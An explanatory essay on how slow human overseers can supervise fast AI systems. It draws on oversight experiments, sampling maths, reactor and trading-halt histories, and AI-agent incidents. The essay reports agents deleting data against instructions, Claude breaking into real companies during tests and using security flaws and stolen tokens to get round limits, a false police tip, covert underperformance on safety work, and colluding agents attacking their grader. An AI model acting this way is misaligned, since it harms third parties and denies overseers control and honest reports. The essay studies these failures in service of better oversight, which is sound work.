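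Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap in ability. They had AI models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating, as used in chess, from a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

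The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, but every step has to succeed.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
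| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, at 51.7 per cent, but this is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

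The games also differed in which side gained more from being cleverer. In Debate and Wargames, cleverer guards did better, while cleverer Houdinis did about as well as less clever ones. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than guards did. An overseer who can choose the form of oversight should pick one in which cleverness helps the guard more than the Houdini.

Simple games may also limit how much extra skill helps. Engels and colleagues also had models write programs to play a counting game, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. The first player can always win, even against a superintelligence, by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21.

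The newest experiments show more about when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In one pairing, the strong model solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

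Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less for itself once a critic was involved, and treated the critic's opinion as a report to summarise. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange, so a judge short of time may need only one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

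*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, the method improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, but the two stronger judges did slightly worse.

If one paper's result holds up, the many experiments that use a weak AI model in place of a human judge may underestimate what people can do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI models. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological discoveries that only experts would know well. Debate helped people correct their judgements, especially those who had been less confident. Its effects on weak AI judges ranged from significant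 improvement to lower accuracy.

These experiments varied how capable each side was, what the judge could see, or how the debaters argued, but none varied speed. In some of them, the judge may have been faster than the debaters, because smaller models usually write faster than larger ones. A researcher could test the effect of speed by keeping the debaters and judge the same and giving the judge less and less time to read.

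Engels and colleagues do give a formula in which speed could matter. If each test of oversight fails with probability *p*, and a test occurs once every period *τ*, then the chance of still having control after time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

If a system is tested once a month and each test has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of having kept control falls to half after 69 months, or nearly six years. If a faster system went through 100 equally risky tests a month, this would take three weeks.

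### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each manuscript took a mathematician a 40-hour week to check, one person would need about 15 years to check them all.

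Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from that paper. Mathematical proofs are not robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because one error was enough to undermine three papers, and someone who checked a random selection of lines would probably have missed it.

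About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes what people must still check themselves.

First, they have to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code looks correct, but it lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would not accept a proof of this version, because it is false. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse, because Lean could then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

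Of the 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

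At its best, the division of labour spares people from reading the proof at all. Anthropic's AI-generated Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. At ten words a line, a person would need more than four years of eight-hour working days to read it. A computer can check the proof instead, and a person who wants to know what it proves needs to understand only a statement of a few lines. The check does need a large computer. Xena's author ran out of memory on his own machine and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

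Other statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Lean's standard library. An AI-generated proof that classifies certain basic building blocks of algebra has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can make it accept a false proof. These problems slow checking down, but checking is still far easier than finding the proofs.

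Mathematics is unusually well suited to slow oversight because its claims are precise, the rules for checking them don't change, and a wrong proof does little damage while people look for the mistake. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw three papers the next day with little harm done. An AI system that sends payments or alters a power grid has none of these advantages unless a person must approve its actions before they take effect.

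### Inspecting one action in eighteen

When an overseer can't check everything and has no machine to do it, the simplest method is to inspect a random sample. A person can read about one eighteenth of what a fast model writes, so suppose that an overseer inspects each action with probability 1/18 and always recognises a bad one. The chance of having caught at least one of *n* bad actions is

1 − (17/18)^*n*.

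| Bad actions so far | Chance that the overseer has caught one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 53 | 95% |

Inspection therefore works well against a system that keeps misbehaving in small ways. An assistant that pads its expense claims every day will probably be caught within two months. But if one bad action is enough to do irreversible harm, the overseer has a 94 per cent chance of missing it, and catching it helps only if the inspection comes before the action takes effect.

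For larger speed ratios, the system must take about 0.7 times *k* bad actions before the overseer has an even chance of catching one, which is 69 at *k* = 100 and about 6,900 at *k* = 10,000. The overseer doesn't have to wait any longer if a fixed share of the system's actions are bad, because an overseer who inspects 20 actions an hour will find bad ones at the same rate whether the system takes 200 actions an hour or 200,000. But the harm the system has done by then grows in proportion to *k*.

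The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises a bad action on seeing it, and recent findings weaken that assumption. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee. If the overseer recognises only half of the bad actions it inspects, the chance of a catch after twelve bad actions falls from 50 per cent to 29.

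## Slow people supervising fast systems in practice

People already supervise many processes that are too fast for them to follow. Nuclear engineers have done so since the 1940s, and stock exchanges since computers took over most of the trading. Programmers now do it whenever they let an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use websites as well as write, work on their files. All three kinds of system have failed at times, and the records are often detailed enough to determine whether the overseers were too slow or the failure had another cause.

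### Nuclear reactors

When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. In a water-cooled reactor, each generation of neutrons takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce the next. If every generation were 0.1 per cent larger than the last, the reactor's power would multiply by about 22,000 in one second, too fast for any operator to intervene.

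Real reactors are much easier to control because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. These come from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, the delay limits how fast it can grow. The table gives calculated doubling times for a uranium-235 reactor.

| Extra neutrons in each generation | Doubling time if no neutrons were delayed | Actual doubling time |
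|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 0.3% | 0.02 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 0.75% | 0.01 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

In the bottom row, the excess is larger than the delayed share, so the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons. Engineers call such a reactor prompt critical. Its power can double several times before a person notices.

On 3 January 1961, during maintenance at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, one of the crew lifted the central control rod about half a metre, when the job required only about ten centimetres. Control rods absorb neutrons, so lifting one speeds up the nuclear reaction. The power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts in a few thousandths of a second, in a reactor built for three megawatts. The explosion killed all three men present, and faster reflexes would not have saved them. Designers afterwards adopted a rule that a reactor must stay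 shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out.

A reactor can go prompt critical safely, though. Operators of TRIGA research reactors do it on purpose, by firing a control rod out of the core with compressed air. The power can exceed 1,000 megawatts for about a hundredth of a second. It then falls without any action by a person or a computer, because the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up. The pulse is far too fast for the operators to control, so they rely on this effect to end it.

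Commercial water-cooled reactors have a milder form of this feedback, along with automatic systems that drop the control rods within a few seconds. In several European countries, designers must assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident.

The Chernobyl reactor lacked these protections. Steam bubbles in its cooling water strengthened the reaction, and the crew had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off some safety systems for a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, the rods needed about 18 seconds to go in, and their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded within about ten seconds. Soviet engineers later gave the remaining reactors of this type a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds and changed the fuel and rods to weaken the dangerous feedback.

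At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, automatic controls stopped the chain reaction within about eight seconds of the first fault. But a valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and cut back the emergency supply. They had plenty of time to act but were badly misinformed, and it took more than two hours for anyone to close off the leak. About half the core melted.

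Delayed neutrons occur naturally, but engineers had to design reactors that depend on them and leave only the slow decisions to people. AI systems have no natural equivalent. Developers can add a delay by making a system wait for approval before it acts, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, might look for a way around it.

### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. US regulators reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth with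 each other. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

An automatic rule at the exchange paused trading for five seconds after the futures had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. A person can notice in five seconds that something is wrong, but can't find out what. The pause seems to have worked without anyone needing to understand the crash, because it interrupted the feedback between the programs and let buyers return.

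The trouble lasted longer in individual shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. A rule existed for halting the whole stock market, but only after a fall of at least 10 per cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, so the slow overseers could undo some of what they had failed to prevent.

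Researchers still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues (2017) found that the fastest traders didn't change their behaviour as prices fell. They concluded that these traders didn't start the crash, though they may have made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

Regulators responded with more halts. Trading in a US share now pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of an allowed range for 15 seconds, and the whole market pauses for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 per cent. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Trading resumed smoothly each time, though nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

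Halts have sometimes done harm. On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts on 471 shares and funds. The value of many of the funds depended on the shares they held, and with some of those shares halted, traders couldn't work out a fair price for the funds. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days in use, and the authorities then withdrew it. Unlike a reactor, traders adapt to the overseer's rule, and those who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it arrives. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and a colleague, uses a model to explain how this can make prices more volatile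 as they approach the limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order fining the company, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused a setting that, on the missed server, activated a trading function Knight had stopped using years before. That function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through, and it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

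The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight might have lost only about $50 million if it had shut the server down after five minutes, but its staff took 45 minutes. They didn't know which machine was at fault, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The company had no automatic limit to cut off trading once its losses or holdings became too large. The mistake was expensive because the trades were faster than any person could follow. But staff had 45 minutes to stop them, and failed mainly because they didn't understand what was happening.

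Exchange halts gave little protection because they responded to sharp movements in the price of a share, and Knight was losing money by trading badly in 154 shares at once. Sandberg warns that circuit-breakers can miss problems that nobody described beforehand. He adds that the measurement that triggers a halt should be both necessary and sufficient for stopping. If it isn't sufficient, the halt will sometimes interrupt a market that is working well, as when a share falls because of genuine bad news. Some disasters, like Knight's, can happen without triggering a halt if the measurement isn't necessary.

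### Crashes too short to see

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for price movements too brief for any person to have taken part. They defined a crash as a share's price falling at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike as a rise that met the same conditions. They found 18,520 of these events between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 every trading day.

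The pattern of these events changed when they lasted less than about a second. Johnson and colleagues compared this with the roughly 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster needs to realise that his king is in danger. They proposed that below this limit the market becomes a set of programs interacting only with one another. When there are more programs than distinct strategies, many programs do the same thing at once and the price jumps.

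Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer another explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They studied some of the most volatile months in the same years and attributed the crashes mainly to regulation. American rules allowed a type of large order that could use up all the offers at one exchange without first looking for better prices deeper in the others. If they are right, people could prevent many of the crashes by slowly rewriting a rule, without having to react to crashes as they happen.

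A program competing on speed also falls behind if it stops to check whether it is right. Sandberg mentions that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Programs that stopped to check the date would have traded too late. Once prices had moved, even a trader who knew the truth could lose money by acting on it.

### What happens when an agent asks permission

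AI agents can be easier to supervise than markets, because an agent can stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user could take as long as they liked to reply, so in theory this was nearly ideal for a slow overseer.

Claude Code users approve almost all of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97. Most of an agent's commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

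To find out how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had 1,053 professional testers hired for a study. The testers knew only that it was about coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after answering 50 or more requests.

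An automatic classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and they might have paid more attention in their own work. An earlier version of the classifier missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review risky changes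 to important systems.

Users are much more careful when the agent presents a plan, rejecting 39 per cent of plans compared with 3 per cent of requests for a single action. Plans come up less often and explain in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a single command may be a line of code that looks like the many before it. People can evidently exercise judgement over an agent when the question is worth their attention.

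Speed affects these reviews indirectly, because a faster agent makes more requests. A user who gets 200 requests a day and spends 15 seconds on each needs 50 minutes. If the agent worked ten times as fast, spending the same time on each request would take more than eight hours. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

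### Damage before anyone could stop it

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it. Deleting a database takes a moment, so Lemkin had no chance to intervene once the command ran. But the agent also did not need the ability to delete live data, and Replit afterwards began separating test databases from live ones.

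In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to her account on social media, the agent lost this instruction when it condensed a long history to save space, and began deleting messages. She told it to stop from her phone, which had no effect, so she had to run to the computer it was using in another room. She had noticed the problem in time and knew what to do, but was delayed by having to reach a control that worked.

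Anthropic's staff have had similar trouble. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. Claude also tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A classifier blocked those commands before they ran, but a person checking a minute later might have been too late to save the training jobs.

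More serious incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was testing how well Claude could attack computer systems, and had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, so Claude did have internet access, and it broke into real organisations' systems. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded harmful software, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed.

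Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR.

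The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to review them. Instead, an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is some evidence that it works, but it might still have missed an incident unlike the known ones. The reviewer was also from the same family of models as the systems under review.

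People took seven months to find the January incident, so their reaction time wasn't the main problem. They believed, as Claude had been told, that the tests had no internet access, so they had no reason to look there.

### The false police tip

Anthropic then looked for less serious cases beyond cybersecurity tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

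In most of these cases Claude was trying to finish an ordinary task. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, describes a scientific analysis that required a tool on a university's website. The tool returned errors, so Claude copied the tool's code from the university's server and used a security flaw to run the calculation there. On a local government's map site, another model found an access token in a settings file and used it to request data directly. Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence and describes it as working around a restriction "instead of stopping".

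The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form as if it might know something about a real killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

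Nobody was watching when Claude sent the form. Sending it probably took a few seconds, so a person watching might have been too late to prevent it, but speed doesn't explain why it took more than two months for anyone to find it. According to the summary, Anthropic typically runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times to measure a model's average performance and catch rare behaviour. Staff can't read that many runs, so they have to know what to search for, and at first they were searching for attacks on computer systems.

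Missing information also played a part. The police had no way to recognise a tip from a machine, and the instructions for some of the tests were unclear about what Claude was allowed to do. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents, but adds that people give agents unclear tasks every day. A spam filter, which needed no information about Claude, kept the tip from harming an investigation.

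Anthropic afterwards disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had already built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can then decide what to do about the action without having had to react in time to prevent it.

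### Work that waits for people

Human involvement also limits how fast these systems can work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of the changes to its code still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

The figure suggests that AI hadn't yet pushed people out of the process, but it doesn't measure how much control they had. A programmer who spends an afternoon redesigning a change has contributed to it, but presumably so has one who types a single sentence of guidance. The testers who approved dangerous commands were also taking part. To judge the quality of oversight at DeepMind, we would need to know how many serious mistakes its programmers caught and how many they missed.

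Software repair is a job in which only one stage has sped up. AI systems can now find many security flaws, but somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total had been fixed.

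Some of the reports may have been recent, so the final share could be much higher. But a backlog grows whenever new reports arrive faster than people deal with them, even if everyone involved is careful and well informed. More maintainers would help, since they can repair different flaws at the same time. So would AI systems that write and test the repairs, if the maintainers can trust them. Until the flaws are repaired, an attacker with a similar AI system can look for them too.

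### Limits of the evidence

Reactors and trading programs don't try to deceive or resist their supervisors. If an opponent that wanted to stay hidden had been behind the stuck valve at Three Mile Island or the problem with Knight's server, the operators and traders would probably have taken even longer to work out what was wrong.

Claude's persistence is a little closer to the thought experiments because Claude treated restrictions as obstacles, but it was still trying to complete tasks that people had given it. Anthropic writes in its description of auto mode that it doesn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. However, the known incidents are only those that somebody found and made public. They wouldn't include an agent that concealed its actions well, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

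Present agents, which write perhaps 18 times as fast as a person reads, are far slower than the minds in Vinge's and Yudkowsky's stories. When overseers have failed so far, it has mostly been because they weren't paying attention or didn't know what was going on, and better alarms or clearer questions could have helped them. Those may not be enough at much higher speeds. If Knight's losses had built up a million times as fast, the whole episode would have lasted 2.7 milliseconds, and even a trader who understood the fault could not have stopped it by hand.

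## Ways to keep control despite the gap

Knight could have protected itself by running its trading program more slowly, giving a second program the power to cut it off, or setting a loss limit before the market opened. Institutions offer some protection too, as when the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash. Proposals for controlling fast AI systems use the same remedies, and some people want developers to hold back the strongest systems until the remedies improve.

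### Slowing the machine

Lester Leong, who ran the StarCraft test (and is not the Leong who studied stick balancing), proposed running a very capable AI on hardware slow enough that people could keep up. Leong imagines an Einstein whose brain works so slowly that he takes 40 years instead of ten to find the theory of relativity. The theory is just as good, and anyone following his reasoning has four times as long to do it.

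Slowing a mind in software on a fast computer would be easier than using slow hardware, but Leong thinks it would also make escape easier. A mind that got out of the software would presumably regain its speed. On slow hardware, better programming could still make a mind think faster than its owners expect. Leong allows that somebody might one day run a model as good as GPT-4 on a 1980s computer.

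Slowing the faster mind helps most when a harmful plan involves little waiting. If a plan needs 1,000 hours of thought and nothing else, slowing the mind from *k* = 1,000 to *k* = 100 gives the overseer ten hours instead of one. If the plan also has to wait two days for deliveries, the overseer's time rises only from 49 hours to 58. An owner can also undo part of the benefit by replacing one fast copy with ten slow ones. Each is easier to follow, but together they produce as much for people to read as before.

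An overseer can make the system wait for approval at set points instead of slowing all of its thinking. For example, an agent might take one hour to do a job that would take a person ten. If it stops three times and waits 20 minutes for each answer, the job takes two hours, which is still five times as fast as the person. If it stops 30 times, the job takes 11 hours, which is longer than the person would take. Overseers therefore have a reason to save approvals for steps that nobody can undo. They may also review those steps more carefully, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions.

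Competition makes these measures hard to sustain. Customers already pay Anthropic double for a faster version of the same model, so a company that slowed its models for safety would probably lose business to one that did not. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was not about speed, but a customer who wanted a faster model could change suppliers just as easily.

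Competition does less harm if the same limit applies to everyone. European law requires heavy lorries to carry a device that holds them to about 90 kilometres an hour, and a haulier loses little by obeying because its rivals have the same device. A speed limit on models would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't check how fast a model runs in another country's data centre as easily as police can test a lorry at the roadside. Slowness also matters less in some markets than in others, since a lawyer can wait ten minutes for a draft contract but a trader who waits that long will miss the price they wanted.

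The StarCraft test measured how much slowness hurts a player. To find out how much slowing a system helps its overseer, researchers would have to train systems to work more slowly, then measure how many more of their harmful actions people catch and how much useful work is lost. The benefit would probably be small where people aren't looking.

### Fast delegates and who checks them

An overseer who cannot keep up can delegate oversight to a faster system, as Anthropic does when its classifiers screen Claude's commands. The person then supervises that system at a slower pace, setting its task, reviewing its record and answering only the questions it passes on.

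Leong later proposed using a weaker but much faster AI as a guard, which would examine whatever a stronger, slower AI tried to send out before it took effect. Leong argues that a fast enough guard would get many chances to notice a catastrophe coming, because catastrophes come at the end of long chains of physical steps. Leong accepts that the proposal works only if people build the system this way from the start, because it can't contain a fast mind that is already loose.

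The guard also has the problem of Vinge's fast dog, since extra time won't help it recognise a plan it could never understand. To find out how serious this is, Leong has suggested giving the weaker of two models a speed advantage and seeing whether it can supervise the stronger one on a task where it fails at equal speed.

A delegate that understands the plan might still join it. Drexler, whose ideas about confinement Vinge attacked, has made the fullest case that people can prevent such collusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligence need not be a single mind with its own goals, because developers could get the same abilities from many separate systems, each with a limited job. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, examines what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence, and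 concludes that collusion among systems that only answer questions "can readily be avoided".

Developers can make it harder for AI systems to collude by training them differently, giving them different information and rewarding them for exposing one another's errors. Similar conditions hinder cartels. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high without ever discussing it, but fifty bidders who have never met, know different things and can earn a reward by reporting each other will find it much harder to collude. If each of 20 AI systems has a 90 per cent chance of joining a plot, and they decide independently, all 20 will join only 12 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, the figure is 90 per cent.

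OpenAI's agents behaved more like the copies when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) adds that some OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. These incidents are good evidence against using copies of a model to guard each other, but weaker evidence against Drexler's mixed group, which nobody has tested at this level of ability. However, only a few companies make the best models, and those models learn from much of the same text, so real variety may be hard to get.

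Some of Drexler's critics doubt that variety would be enough. Very capable systems might predict each other so well that they could reach a bargain that harms people without communicating at all. This seems more plausible for two debaters than for a large group with different jobs, and the critics are describing what such minds could do, not what training will produce. Overseers can also give some delegates work that requires no trust. For example, a clever system can suggest where to look for a proof while a simple program checks every step.

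Most delegates need a checker, and that checker may need one too. If each overseer can supervise a system ten times as fast as itself, a person needs a chain of six links to supervise a system a million times as fast (*k* = 1,000,000). The whole chain holds 94 per cent of the time if each link holds with probability 0.99, but only 53 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.9.

Having several guards check the same actions helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each guard misses one bad action in ten, two independent guards would both miss one in a hundred. But if half of each guard's misses come from a shared blind spot, the pair would miss about one in 19, and a hundred such guards would still miss one in 20.

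The chain of delegates checking delegates has to end with one that people trust for some reason other than another delegate's word. People can get that reason by testing the delegate beforehand, when they can take months to try it on recorded cases whose answers they already know. A delegate with a narrow job is also easier to test than the system it watches. The tests are less convincing if the delegate can tell that it is being tested, as some Claude models have. It would help to know how often delegates from different companies miss the same things, and whether they still report each other when they could gain by keeping quiet.

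### Rules, values and stopping conditions

People can also make the important decisions before the system starts, when its speed doesn't matter yet. They can train values into it, write rules for it, or agree on the conditions for stopping it.

Vinge rejected built-in rules. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly inferior to one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints, including that they refused requests too readily.

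But a rule makes a machine less useful only if it forbids something the customer wants. Most customers lose nothing when a model refuses to help make a biological weapon. Vinge's objection is much stronger against a broad rule, such as one requiring a person's permission for every action. Overseers want broad rules because narrow ones leave gaps. For example, an agent that must never delete a customer's record might obey by replacing every entry with a blank.

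Speed makes gaps in the rules matter sooner. If a rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of a million, an official who decides 50 cases a day will meet such a case about once in 55 years of daily work. A system that works 1,000 times as fast will meet one every 20 days. If a committee takes six months to amend the rule, the official will probably never notice the delay, but the system will have made about nine mistakes.

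Trained values are supposed to cover cases that nobody foresaw. A system that cares about the customer wouldn't blank the record, even without a rule against it. But people can read a rule, and they can't yet read a system's values reliably. Training may also produce a value that resembles the intended one only until circumstances change. Evolution similarly produced sexual desire, which led to reproduction less reliably once people had contraception. Developers can set a few firm rules where a mistake would be irreversible and rely on trained judgement elsewhere. To trust this combination, they would need evidence that the system behaves well in situations unlike its training, including when it believes nobody is watching.

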